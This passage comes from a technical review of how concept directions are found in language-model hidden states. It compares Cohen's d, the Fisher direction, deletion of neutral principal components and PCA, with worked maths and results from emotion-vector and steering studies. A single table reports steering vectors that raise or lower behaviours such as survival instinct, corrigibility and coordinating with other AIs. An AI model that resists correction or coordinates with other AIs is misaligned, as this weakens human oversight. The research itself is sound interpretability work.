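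Many neurons with a high d may carry the same information. Two neurons that each have a d of 1 give a combined d of 1.41 if they vary independently within the sets, but only 1 if they always move together. On average, 4,135 neurons in Llama's layer 12 passed the threshold. If they all varied independently, their best combination would have a d above 50. Many of them probably respond to the same few differences between the prompts instead.

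Steering the selected neurons raised the average trait rating to 9.11 out of 10, compared with 9.43 for an earlier method that changes about 21,000 neurons. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also fell less. It dropped by 10 points when the researchers strengthened traits and 5 when they weakened them, compared with 16 and 41 for the earlier method. However, the GSM8K results come from a gentler setting, at which the average trait rating was 8.02. The researchers varied the steering strength and the size cut-off but kept the d threshold at 0.8, so the experiments do not isolate d's contribution.

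### Grading a direction

Researchers can also use d to score a finished direction. They compute it on held-out texts, because the texts used to find the direction would inflate the score. The score is easier to interpret when compared with the largest d that any direction could reach.

Let W be the within-class covariance matrix, pooled over the two sets. Along a direction u, the gap between the means is u·m and the within-class variance is uᵀWu, so

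d(u) = u·m / √(uᵀWu)

To find the maximum, rescale the space so that the within-class spread is 1 in every direction. This means replacing u with v = W^(1/2)u, which gives

d = v·(W^(−1/2)m) / ‖v‖

The right-hand side is the dot product of a unit vector with W^(−1/2)m. It is largest when the two vectors point the same way, so v is proportional to W^(−1/2)m and u is proportional to W⁻¹m. This u is the Fisher direction, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, and its d is √(mᵀW⁻¹m).

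For example, suppose the mean difference is (1, 1) and the within-class variances are 1 and 9, with no covariance. Then W⁻¹m is (1, 1/9).

| Direction | Gap | Within-class spread | Cohen's d | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 2.24 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| First axis only (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Fisher direction (0.99, 0.11) | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.77 |

The mean difference has the widest gap but the lowest d, because it gives the noisy second coordinate as much weight as the first. Ignoring the second coordinate raises d, and giving it a ninth of the first coordinate's weight raises d further.

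The mean difference and the Fisher direction coincide when the within-class spread is the same in all directions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) proves that they also stay close when the largest and smallest variances are not too far apart. If the largest variance is κ times the smallest, the mean difference reaches at least 2√κ/(1 + κ) of the maximum d, by a standard result called the Kantorovich inequality. For a ratio of 9 this is 60%, so the example is the worst case for its variances. For a ratio of 100, the guarantee falls to about 20%. Hidden states usually vary far more in some directions than in others, so the loss can be substantial.

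The mean difference is better than the Fisher direction for some purposes, even though the Fisher direction has a higher d. Marks and Tegmark multiply by the inverse covariance when they want to classify new statements of the same kind, but use the plain mean difference when they want the truth direction itself. In the example, the concept shifts the average hidden state by (1, 1), even though the second coordinate is a noisy indicator of whether the concept is present. Deleting the mean difference direction from the hidden states would remove the whole gap between the averages, while deleting the Fisher direction would leave 62% of it.

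### Estimating the covariance

The mean difference requires only two averages, while the Fisher direction also requires the inverse of W. For Llama 3 8B, W has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With 100 texts in each set, the estimated W has nonzero variance along at most 198 of 4,096 perpendicular directions. Along the rest, all the texts within a set have the same projection. The estimated W therefore has no inverse, and any gap between the sets along those directions gives an infinite d, even if the labels are random.

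With more texts than coordinates, the covariance matrix can be inverted, but the inverse may still be unreliable. Sampling error tends to make the variance look too small in the directions where it is smallest, and the inverse gives those directions the most weight. If the true variance along a direction is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.01, its weight is ten times too large.

Regularisation limits this by adding a constant γ to the variance in every direction before inverting, which gives (W + γI)⁻¹m, where I is the identity matrix. A direction with an estimated variance of zero now has a weight proportional to 1/γ instead of an infinite one. As γ approaches zero, the result approaches the Fisher direction (if W has an inverse), and as γ grows, it approaches the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, the covariance is known exactly, so regularisation can only lower d. A γ of 1 gives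 a d of 1.03, and a γ of 10 gives 0.79. When the covariance is estimated, some regularisation often raises d on new texts, and a researcher can choose γ by testing several values on texts set aside in advance.

Pham and colleagues measure how well the classes separate with mᵀ(W + γI)⁻¹m. When γ is zero, this is the square of the largest d that any direction can give. When they steered models, however, the mean difference did better overall than the regularised Fisher direction. They suggest that a reliable covariance estimate would need many more samples. Another explanation follows from Marks and Tegmark's argument. However many samples are used, the direction that best separates two sets may not be the one along which the concept moves the hidden states.

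### Differences that Cohen's d misses

Cohen's d compares averages, so it can be zero for two sets that are easy to tell apart. For example, if the concept texts have projections of −4 and 4 on a direction and the neutral texts have projections of −1 and 1, both averages are zero and so is d, even though every concept text is farther from zero than every neutral text. The mean difference cannot find a direction like this, because the two sets have the same average along it.

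Pham and colleagues address this by transforming the hidden states before subtracting the means. They multiply each hidden state by a large random matrix, then apply a function that treats positive and negative numbers differently. This function includes an absolute value term, which turns a difference in spread into a difference in averages. In the example, the average absolute value is 4 in the concept set and 1 in the neutral set.

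Clusters cause a similar problem. If half of the concept texts are shifted from neutral by (2, 2) and the other half by (2, −2), the mean difference is (2, 0), which keeps only the shift the two clusters share. If the shifts are (0, 2) and (0, −2), the mean difference is zero. Curved structure can also hide a concept. For example, if the concept texts form a ring around the neutral texts, the two averages coincide and d is zero in every direction, although distance from the centre separates the sets perfectly. Henry lists as a limitation of S that it assumes a straight boundary can roughly separate the two sets.

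Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, looked for differences in spread where the averages barely differed. They compared three pairs of topics:

- computer science and Shakespeare
- information security and the theory of computation
- hateful and non-hateful tweets about the 2020 US presidential election

Each topic had 100 sentences. The researchers ran them through GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and BERT-large, an older model that reads text in both directions, and averaged the final layer's hidden states over each sentence. They then divided the average cosine distance between sentences from different sets by the average cosine distance between sentences from the same set, so a ratio of 1 means no separation.

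To compare the spreads, they reduced the hidden states to 50 principal components and computed a covariance matrix for each set. They then measured the size of the difference between the two matrices relative to their average size. Covariance matrices estimated from 100 sentences are noisy, so this number is above zero even for identical populations. To see how large a difference chance alone would produce, they shuffled the labels 1,000 times.

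| Pair | Model | Distance ratio | Covariance difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.406 | 1.238 | < 0.001 |
| | BERT-large | 1.487 | 1.267 | < 0.001 |
| Information security and theory of computation | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.358 | 1.268 | < 0.001 |
| | BERT-large | 1.505 | 1.195 | < 0.001 |
| Hateful and non-hateful tweets | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.012 | 0.416 | 0.025 |
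| | BERT-large | 1.012 | 0.492 | 0.130 |

Distance barely separated the two sets of tweets, and their covariances differed at the 5% level in only one of the two models. Telling the models to classify each tweet as hateful or not did not help, with p-values of 0.058 and 0.165. Ponde and colleagues conclude that neither the location nor the shape of the two sets reliably indicates hate speech.

That conclusion is too strong, because the distance ratio has the same weakness as Henry's S. It compares the gap with variation in all directions, most of which may have nothing to do with hate speech. For hidden states scaled to length one, a ratio of average cosine distances equals 1 + S²/2, so a ratio of 1.012 corresponds to an S of about 0.15. If the spread were equal along 50 directions and zero along the rest, the mean difference would have a d of about 1.1 and an AUROC of 0.78. Computing d on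 held-out tweets would show whether the true figure is higher or lower. The result also comes from one dataset and only the final layer, and the study's examples of hateful tweets include fairly mild political insults. The experiment suggests that hatefulness accounts for little of the variation among these tweets, but it is weaker evidence that no direction separates them.

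## The case for removing the principal components of neutral text

The Fisher direction gives little weight to directions along which texts vary for reasons unrelated to the concept, but computing it requires inverting a covariance matrix that is hard to estimate well from most datasets. A simpler method finds the few directions along which neutral texts differ most, which are their leading principal components, and removes them from the concept direction. Neutral texts lack the concept, so these differences should come from something else, such as topic, length or style. LAT, by contrast, uses the leading component as the concept direction.

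Removing the principal components of neutral text can eliminate chance differences between the two sets of texts. If each set has n texts and the variance along some direction is λ, the chance difference between their means along that direction has a variance of 2λ/n. Chance differences are therefore largest along the directions of highest variance.

Deletion can also make the scores of new texts less noisy. Suppose neutral texts have a variance of 1,000 along their first component and 1 along every other component. If a concept direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the first component, the scores along it have a variance of 0.1² × 1,000 + 0.99, or about 11, which is a standard deviation of 3.3. Deleting the component reduces the standard deviation to 1. If the concept has no effect along that component, Cohen's d more than triples.

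### Anthropic's emotion vectors

The best-known use of the method is in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by researchers at Anthropic, its developer. The researchers computed a direction for each of 171 emotions in four steps.

1. Have the model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. This gives 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total.
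2. Average each story's hidden states from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. Average the results over all the stories for an emotion, then subtract the average over all the emotions.
4. Run the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, find the leading principal components that together explain 50% of the variance, and delete them from every emotion vector.

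The third step already removes most of the average effect of topic, because every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics. Sofroniew and colleagues added the fourth step because properties of the text unrelated to emotion sometimes still affected the projections.

They report that the deletion reduced fluctuations from token to token, but that their qualitative findings also hold with the raw vectors. The study's main results, including that steering with the vectors changes the model's preferences, are therefore not evidence that the deletion is necessary. Each emotion had 1,200 stories on matched topics, so there may have been few accidental differences between emotions left to delete.

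### Deletion compared with down-weighting

Let v be the concept direction and let U be the matrix whose columns are the components to delete. The product Uᵀv lists the projections of v onto these components, and multiplying by U turns the list back into a vector. Subtracting this vector gives the cleaned direction:

v′ = v − UUᵀv

Suppose neutral texts vary most along u = (0.8, 0.6) and the concept vector is v = (1, 2). The projection of v onto u is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2, so the part to delete is 2u = (1.6, 1.2). This leaves v′ = (−0.6, 0.8), which is perpendicular to u. The deletion reduces the vector's squared length by 80%, from 5 to 1. Steering with v′ doesn't change the hidden state's projection onto u at the layer where the researcher adds v′.

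The Fisher direction also reduces the influence of noisy directions, but without removing them entirely. If the mean difference has a coordinate a along a component with variance λ, the Fisher direction gives that component a weight of a/λ. Deletion sets the weight to zero for the leading components and leaves it at a for the rest.

The earlier example for the Fisher direction had within-class variances of 1 and 9 along the two axes. If neutral text has the same variances, the second axis explains 90% of the total variance, so the 50% rule removes it. The table gives Cohen's d for two possible mean differences.

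| Direction | Cohen's d if the mean difference is (1, 1) | Cohen's d if it is (0.5, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| Mean difference after deletion | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Fisher direction | 1.05 | 1.12 |

Deleting the noisy axis does nearly as well as using the Fisher direction when the mean difference is (1, 1), but it halves d when the mean difference is (0.5, 3), because most of the concept then lies along that axis.

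The Fisher direction performs better in both cases because the example treats the covariance as known. When researchers have to estimate the covariance, deletion is easier because it requires only the leading components, which can often be estimated reasonably well from a modest number of texts. Deletion also doesn't require estimating the covariance of the concept texts, so researchers can use one set of neutral texts for all 171 emotions.

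The disadvantage of removing components is that the cut-off is abrupt. If the first three components explain 30%, 21% and 20% of the variance, the 50% rule removes the second and leaves the third unchanged. The Fisher direction would scale these two by nearly the same amount, because it divides each coordinate by its variance.

Researchers used a similar method on word vectors before they applied the idea to language models. In *All-but-the-Top* (2018), Jiaqi Mu and Pramod Viswanath subtracted the average vector from each word vector and removed the top few principal components, which partly reflected how common each word was. The resulting vectors did better on tasks such as judging whether two words have similar meanings.

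Mu and Viswanath computed the components from the same vectors they were cleaning. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) does the same with emotion shift vectors, deleting their top components on the assumption that these components reflect the task. This is riskier than using neutral text, because the largest differences between emotion vectors may be emotional. In the Anthropic study, PC1 of the 171 emotion vectors tracks valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is), so deleting it would remove much of what the vectors represent.

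### Tests of raw and cleaned directions

The strongest evidence for deletion comes from Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, a paper for a November 2026 workshop. They tested raw and cleaned directions separately in two small models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 3B. Their texts came from GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments labeled by emotion. They used 7,417 comments to compute directions for eight emotions, subtracting the average of the other seven emotions' means from each emotion's mean. They then applied the 50% rule to 12,810 neutral comments.

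They also combined the eight directions into a valence direction by subtracting the average of the four unpleasant emotions from the average of the four pleasant ones. They compared it with a sentiment direction, the mean difference between positive and negative texts from other datasets. The table shows the main results.

| Measure | 0.5B, raw | 0.5B, cleaned | 3B, raw | 3B, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
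| Average AUROC for the eight emotions | 0.616 | 0.883 | 0.611 | 0.891 |
| Cosine between valence and sentiment, tweets | 0.076 | 0.717 | 0.166 | 0.664 |
| Steering effect of the valence direction, tweets | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.276 | 1.214 |
| Accuracy of a sentiment classifier, tweets | 88.7% | 88.0% | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| Accuracy of a sentiment classifier, film reviews | 81.9% | 81.8% | 79.1% | 78.2% |

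By Salgado's formula, the rise in AUROC corresponds to an increase in d from about 0.4 to 1.7 in both models. These figures are averages over all layers. The other rows come from one layer per model, which Khan and colleagues chose based on how well the cleaned directions identified emotions. Those rows may therefore favour the cleaned directions somewhat.

The steering effect is how much steering changes the log-probability of the answer "positive" relative to that of "negative". The largest effect among 50 random directions was 0.187 in the smaller model and 0.590 in the larger one. The raw valence direction had no more effect than some random directions, while the cleaned one had about twice the largest random effect.

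Removing the neutral components raised AUROC but did not help the classifiers, probably because each classifier received a text's projections onto all eight emotion directions. Suppose the first projection is x + 3z and the second is y + z, where z is noise from a neutral component. Subtracting three times the second from the first cancels z. A classifier can learn to do this from its training data, but a researcher who uses one direction at a time cannot. Removal should therefore matter most for single directions, and Cohen's d measures the separation along a single direction.

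The two Qwen models are also an extreme case, because a single component at the chosen layer explained 99.74% of the variance of neutral text in the smaller model and 99.12% in the larger one. In the smaller model, the variance along this component was more than 300,000 times the average along the other 895 directions, so even a tiny overlap with it could overwhelm the signal from an emotion direction. The component may reflect text length, because many language models give the first token an unusually large hidden state, and averaging over tokens dilutes that state more in longer texts.

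Khan and colleagues point out that any threshold between 30% and 70% would have deleted the same component at these layers. Their results therefore support deleting one dominant component, but provide little evidence about the 50% rule in models whose variance is less concentrated.

Deletion made much less difference in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026), which repeated the Anthropic procedure on Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new stories and 500 neutral dialogues, and Hollowell applied PCA to the 171 emotion vectors. Deletion raised the correlation between PC1 and human ratings of valence from 0.681 to 0.720, and the correlation between PC2 and arousal, which is how activated or calm an emotion is, from 0.619 to 0.668. These gains are small compared with the uncertainty, since only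 45 emotions had human ratings and the 95% confidence interval for the valence correlation after deletion runs from 0.54 to 0.85. Deletion may have helped less here because the stories' topics were matched across emotions, unlike those of Reddit comments, which also differ in length from one emotion to another.

Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did not test whether deletion helps, although one of their results looks like evidence for it. In *Reading Between The Lines*, they built a simulator in which lawyers can practise questioning witnesses. To compare real and simulated testimony, they computed directions for 23 emotions in Llama 3.1 8B, using 125 stories per emotion and 250 neutral stories for the 50% rule. They then ranked the 23 emotions for each held-out story, with 40 such stories per emotion. On average, the correct emotion ranked 3.9, with about 13% of the other emotions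 above it.

Vetticaden and colleagues describe this as an improvement from the rank of 12 expected by chance. This result shows that the cleaned directions can distinguish emotions, but the raw directions might have done as well. Testing whether the deletion helped would require knowing the average rank of the raw directions on the same stories.

Other replications applied the 50% rule with neutral sets of very different sizes:

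- Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, used 40 neutral stories and nine stories per emotion. PC1's correlation with human valence ratings peaked at 0.76 in Apertus 8B and 0.83 in Gemma 4 E4B, close to the 0.81 that Sofroniew and colleagues reported for Claude. Arousal was weaker, with a peak of 0.45.
- Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, used 200 factual dialogues and the full number of emotion stories with Llama 3.1 8B. In 9 of 12 short scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it, the intended emotion's vector had the highest cosine with the hidden state.
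- *Gemotions*, a self-published replication on Gemma 4 31B, used 1,200 neutral dialogues. PC1 tracked valence at all 11 layers tested, but PC2 separated hostile emotions from tranquil ones and did not map cleanly onto arousal.

These results suggest that the whole procedure works in several models, at least for valence, but they do not show how much removing the principal components of neutral text contributes.

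### The 50% cut and the risk of deleting the concept

The 50% threshold is a convention that later studies took from Sofroniew and colleagues. It can remove one component or several dozen, depending on how the variance of neutral text is distributed across components. The threshold does not depend on the concept, so there is no reason to expect the same value to suit fear, honesty and reasoning.

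In Gemma 2 27B, deletion removed 18% of the emotion vectors' variance, much more than chance overlap would account for. Hollowell's 500 neutral dialogues vary along at most 499 components. The leading half of any set of components explains at least half of its variance, so the rule deleted at most 250 of 4,608 dimensions. A random vector would lose no more than about 5% of its squared length on average. The emotion vectors evidently overlapped with the main directions of neutral text, but the 18% figure is not enough to tell whether the overlap was noise or emotion.

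Some of the variation in neutral text could be emotional, because texts without an obvious emotion can still differ in warmth or urgency. If a leading component of the neutral dialogues runs from relaxed conversation to urgent requests, deleting it also removes part of the arousal signal. In Hollowell's results for the model's input vectors, before any layer has processed them, deletion raised the correlation for valence from 0.378 to 0.479 but lowered the one for arousal from 0.282 to 0.179. This is only weak evidence for the concern, because with 45 emotions neither arousal correlation is significantly different from zero at the 5% level.

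Khan and colleagues also warn that deletion may discard useful information about sentiment. Their classifiers' accuracy fell in all four comparisons, by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. Losses this small could be due to chance, but we would also expect them if the deleted component carried a little information about sentiment.

Deletion also leaves some confounds in place. If a researcher subtracts the average of neutral dialogues from the average of fear stories, the result includes the difference between stories and dialogues. The neutral components describe how dialogues differ from one another, so they may not contain this difference. Sofroniew and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing stories with stories in the third step and using dialogues only for the deletion.

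Even after this deletion, a cleaned vector's highest projection may not fall on an emotional word. Hollowell found that at least 52% of the cleaned vectors had their highest projections on structural tokens that express no concept. Some of these peaks may still reflect emotion, since Tigges and colleagues found that models can summarise the sentiment of a passage at punctuation marks.

A researcher can check each neutral component before deleting it by reading the neutral texts with the highest and lowest projections onto it. If the two groups differ in length or topic, deletion is probably safe. If one group is noticeably more fearful, the component contains part of the fear direction, and the neutral set needs better screening. After deletion, the researcher can compute d on held-out texts for both the raw and the cleaned direction to see whether the separation improved.

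## Is the concept the largest source of variance?

Deleting neutral components depends on the largest variation in neutral text being unrelated to the concept. Taking PC1 of the pooled concept and neutral texts as the concept direction depends on the concept being the largest source of variation in the pool. This second condition is demanding, as a short calculation shows.

### The variance condition

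Let δ be the mean difference and W the within-class covariance. If the two sets are equally large, their averages lie δ/2 on either side of the overall average, so the gap adds δδᵀ/4 to the covariance of the pooled hidden states:

C = W + δδᵀ/4

The variance along a unit vector u is therefore uᵀWu + (u·δ)²/4. The first term is the spread within the sets, whatever its cause, and the second comes from the gap between their means. PC1 maximises the sum, while Cohen's d depends on the ratio of the gap to the spread, so a direction can have high variance but a low Cohen's d, or the reverse.

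Suppose each set has a spread of 1 along the concept axis and the gap is 4. Cohen's d is then 4, and the two curves overlap by 5%. The variance along this axis is 1 + 16/4 = 5. Along an unrelated axis, such as text length, there is no gap, but the spread is 3, so the variance is 9. PC1 is therefore the length axis, which explains 9/14 of the variance, or 64%, but has a d of zero.

More generally, if the unrelated axis has r times the spread of the concept axis, PC1 is the concept axis only when d exceeds 2√(r² − 1). If a share p of the texts carries the concept, the gap contributes p(1 − p)δδᵀ to the covariance instead of δδᵀ/4, so sets of unequal size make the condition harder to meet.

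| Unrelated spread relative to concept spread | Minimum d, equal sets | Minimum d, one concept text in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 33.2 |

A d of 3.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99, but PC1 can miss even this nearly perfect separation if an unrelated property has twice the concept's spread. The difference in spread can be far larger in real models. In the smaller Qwen model that Khan and colleagues tested, a concept with average spread would need a d of about 1,100 to match the variance of the dominant component of neutral text.

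In this example, the gap lies exactly along one axis. If the gap is (4, 1) instead of (4, 0), PC1 tilts slightly towards the concept, to (0.22, 0.98), and its d rises from zero to 0.63. The Fisher direction has a d of 4.01 on the same data, so a low d for PC1 is poor evidence that the model represents a concept weakly or not at all.

If the gap between the means is large enough, PC1 must lie close to the mean difference. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of W and θ the angle between PC1 and the mean difference. The argument used for reversed differences also shows that sin²θ ≤ 4λ/‖δ‖². In the example, the right-hand side is 2.25, which doesn't restrict θ because sin²θ is never more than 1. With a gap of 12, it would be 0.25, and cos θ would be at least 0.87.

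### Rescaling the coordinates or keeping more components

Researchers often standardise a table before PCA by dividing each column by its standard deviation. In the example with two axes, this gives length and the concept the same variance of 1, so PC1 is undefined and sampling noise would determine its direction.

Standardising helps more if several coordinates carry the concept. If we add a third coordinate with a spread of 1 and a gap of 3, the variance along the mean difference without standardising is 1 + 25/4 = 7.25, which is still less than the length axis's 9. After standardising, the two concept coordinates have a correlation of 0.74, so their shared direction has a variance of 1.74, compared with 1 for length. PC1 is now this concept direction, with a d of 4.8 out of a possible 5. Standardised PCA favours properties that move many coordinates together, so a length effect spread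 over hundreds of coordinates would become PC1 again.

A researcher with labels can do better by dividing each column by its standard deviation among the neutral texts alone, which the gap between the classes doesn't inflate. In the original example, the variances become 5 and 1, and PC1 is the concept axis, with 83% of the variance. If the researcher rescales every direction by its within-class spread, rather than just the coordinates, PC1 becomes the Fisher direction.

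Keeping later components also works in the example, because PC2 is the concept axis, with 36% of the variance and a d of 4. In real data, the concept may be the fourth component, as in Schouten and Bloem's number comparisons, or be spread over several components.

### Im and Li's comparison

The best-known criticism of PCA on these grounds is *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025). It compares four ways to find a steering vector from pairs of texts, one showing a behaviour (h⁺) and one showing its opposite (h⁻): the mean difference, PCA of differences, PCA of all hidden states, and a trained classifier.

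Their theorem concerns the vector v that best turns each h⁻ into its partner h⁺, measured by the average squared error. With μ for the average of the differences and Σ for their covariance, the error splits into two parts:

E‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖² = tr Σ + ‖μ − v‖²

The choice of v affects only the second part, which is zero when v is the mean difference. The mean difference therefore minimises the squared error, and this holds for any set of paired vectors, not only those from a language model.

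The criterion leaves out the model's output, so an error in a coordinate that later layers don't use counts as much as an equal error in one they depend on. It also leaves out the texts that already show the behaviour, and Im and Li's own results show that this matters. On questions where the unsteered model already gave the target answer the highest probability, adding the mean difference lowered that answer's average probability for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points, while the classifier's vector raised it for all seven.

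Im and Li illustrate the weakness of PCA with an idealised dataset in which every difference is the same vector. The mean difference recovers this vector exactly, whereas PCA of differences is undefined because the differences do not vary. But their formula leaves out a step used by Zou and colleagues, who reverse half of the differences. With that step, PC1 would recover the direction perfectly.

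They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model and multiple-choice questions in the format of Panickssery and colleagues. They steered at layer 13 and chose the steering strength using separate validation questions. Each cell below gives the percentage of test questions on which the model chose the answer matching the behaviour, first with the vector added and then with it subtracted. An effective vector should give a high first number and a low second one.

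| Behaviour | Mean difference | PCA of differences | PCA of all hidden states | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 74 / 10 | 48 / 18 | 48 / 34 | 52 / 14 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 90 / 16 | 68 / 48 | 62 / 62 | 82 / 34 |
| One-boxing (in a decision puzzle) | 64 / 24 | 48 / 40 | 50 / 40 | 50 / 28 |
| Refusal | 90 / 20 | 64 / 64 | 66 / 64 | 80 / 48 |
| Awareness of being an AI | 80 / 12 | 32 / 36 | 32 / 36 | 36 / 16 |
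| Survival instinct | 64 / 18 | 58 / 30 | 58 / 28 | 44 / 26 |
| Wealth seeking | 62 / 28 | 56 / 48 | 56 / 48 | 54 / 30 |

The mean difference did best in both directions for every behaviour. All the percentages are even, which suggests 50 test questions per behaviour, so the 6-point gap for wealth seeking could easily be chance. The 22-point gap between the mean difference and PCA of differences for corrigibility is less likely to be chance.

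For refusal, adding and subtracting PC1 gave almost the same accuracy, so the vector had hardly any effect. Either a poor direction or a short vector could explain this. Im and Li scaled each principal component to a length of one and multiplied it by at most 3, but left the mean difference at its natural length. They attribute the classifier's weaker results partly to the small scale of its vector. The table therefore compares vectors that differ in length as well as direction.

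Im and Li's plots avoid this problem, because projecting onto a longer vector changes only the scale of the axis. For corrigibility, they projected the hidden states onto each steering vector and onto the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to it. The two sets of hidden states separated along the mean difference and along the classifier's direction. With both PCA methods, they separated along a direction nearly perpendicular to PC1. This is direct evidence that PC1 missed the concept, though for only one behaviour.

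When PC1 misses the concept, the answer letter is a likely cause. In pairs like Panickssery and colleagues', each difference is t + w or t − w, where t comes from the behaviour and w from the letter. If the two cases are equally common, centring the differences removes t and leaves only w and −w. PC1 is then the letter's direction, however strong the behaviour is.

GPT-4 also scored open-ended answers for each behaviour. The mean difference had the largest effect for four of the seven behaviours, and the classifier had the largest for the other three. PCA of differences had almost no effect. The scores from adding and subtracting its vector never differed by more than half a point on a ten-point scale. The vectors' lengths may again be part of the reason.

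### What better-matched pairs can do

Supporters of PCA can reply that these failures come from the table rather than PCA. Reversing half of the differences keeps the average difference in the table, and matching the pairs reduces the other variation.

In the example with length, we can pair each concept text with a neutral text and subtract the pair's midpoint from both. If the pairs are random, subtracting the midpoint removes half of the variance within the sets but leaves the gap between them unchanged. The variance along the concept axis becomes 0.5 + 4 = 4.5, and the variance along the length axis falls from 9 to 4.5, so the two are equal. If the lengths of paired texts have a correlation of ρ, the variance along the length axis is 4.5(1 − ρ), so any positive correlation makes the concept PC1. With a correlation of 0.5, PC1 explains 67% of the variance and has a d of 4, whereas PCA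 of all hidden states gave a d of zero on the same kind of texts.

Two inputs match most closely when they contain the same text. *LLM-Measure* (2024), which describes a method for scoring texts in social science, uses each text twice, once followed by a prompt that emphasises the positive side of a concept and once by a prompt that emphasises the negative side. Subtracting one input's last-token hidden state from the other's gives one difference vector per text. In replications of three studies, the first principal component of these differences explained far more variance than any other.

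This supports the claim that close matching leaves one dominant source of variance, but it does not show that the source is the concept. The two prompts always differ in the same words, so the dominant direction could instead represent their wording. Centring without reversal could also remove the response to the prompts that all the texts share.

Matching also controls only for properties that the researcher thinks to match or that the shared text keeps the same. Fear stories and neutral stories on the same topics may still differ in length, tense or the number of people in them.

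### What varies more than the concept

A few individual coordinates can account for much of the variation in a model's hidden states. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) studied four older models, GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, using tokens from Wikipedia. Each hidden state has 768 coordinates, but one to five "rogue" coordinates dominated the cosine similarity between tokens in the later layers. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.77. In BERT's eleventh layer, removing one coordinate changed the cosine similarities so much that the new values explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones.

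PCA centres the data by subtracting each coordinate's average, so a coordinate that is always near 180 has no effect on PC1. A coordinate with a large variance is still a danger. Timkey and van Schijndel found exceptionally high variances in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where subtracting the average did not solve the problem.

The rogue coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. If activations are recorded at the last token and only some texts end in a full stop, PC1 may therefore capture punctuation. Ending every text with the same token removes that source of variance.

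High variance did not mean that the model relied on these coordinates. When Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant coordinates of GPT-2 and XLNet to zero in the final layer, the predicted word probabilities hardly changed. The mismatch between variance and effect on predictions was smaller in BERT.

They also compared remedies by how well the corrected similarities agreed with human judgments of word similarity. Standardising the columns worked best. Removing the top seven principal components usually helped too, but not in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. In GPT-2's final layer, no number of removed components made a significant difference. Standardising suits this problem because the extra variance lies along single coordinates, where dividing columns has the most effect.

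*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) also reports such coordinates in the last layers of many modern language models, and finds that they serve to predict frequent words. PC1 in a late layer may therefore partly reflect whether the model is predicting a common word next.

Word length can also be a larger source of variance than the concept. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for parallelograms among word vectors, such as Austria to Vienna and Switzerland to Bern, in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. They found few good ones. The first principal component of the hidden states mainly reflected word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. Taking the difference between the two words in each pair did not help, because the first principal component of the differences mainly reflected how much the words' last tokens differed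 in length.

Li and colleagues recovered much clearer parallelograms with linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions with a large spread between groups relative to the spread within them. With two groups, it gives the Fisher direction. The result is for isolated words in a layer where the hidden state still depends mostly on the word itself, so length may matter less, or differently, for whole texts in middle layers.

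PC1 can also capture a broader concept instead of the narrower one being sought. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) applied PCA to the associations between 32 scales of meaning in language models and in a survey of people. In both, the first component corresponded closely to positive versus negative evaluation. The first three components explained over 45% of the variation in a model with 3 billion parameters and over 33% in one with 70 billion. Although these components describe relations between scales rather than the hidden states of a set of texts, they suggest that PC1 of fear texts and neutral texts might be unpleasantness in general. Such a direction would separate the two sets well, but it would probably also separate sad texts from neutral ones.

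### When a more prominent feature wins

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this kind of competition in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They planted distracting features in the contrast pairs designed by Burns and colleagues and checked what the unsupervised methods found. Their main model was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. PCA did well with the standard prompts and varied less between runs than CCS.

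In the first experiment, the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, using the same word for both texts in a pair. PCA's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and its direction distinguished the two words instead. If hidden states were simple sums of concepts, subtracting one text's hidden state from the other's would have cancelled the word. PCA still found it, which suggests that the word changed how the model represented the rest of the prompt. A property shared by both texts in a pair can therefore remain in their difference.

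The second experiment used a more natural distraction. Each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion of the review, positive or negative, from a character called Alice. The direction PCA found predicted Alice's opinion, not the sentiment of the review. The researchers note that the direction may instead track whether the words "positive" and "negative" in the two statements match. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her view emphatically.

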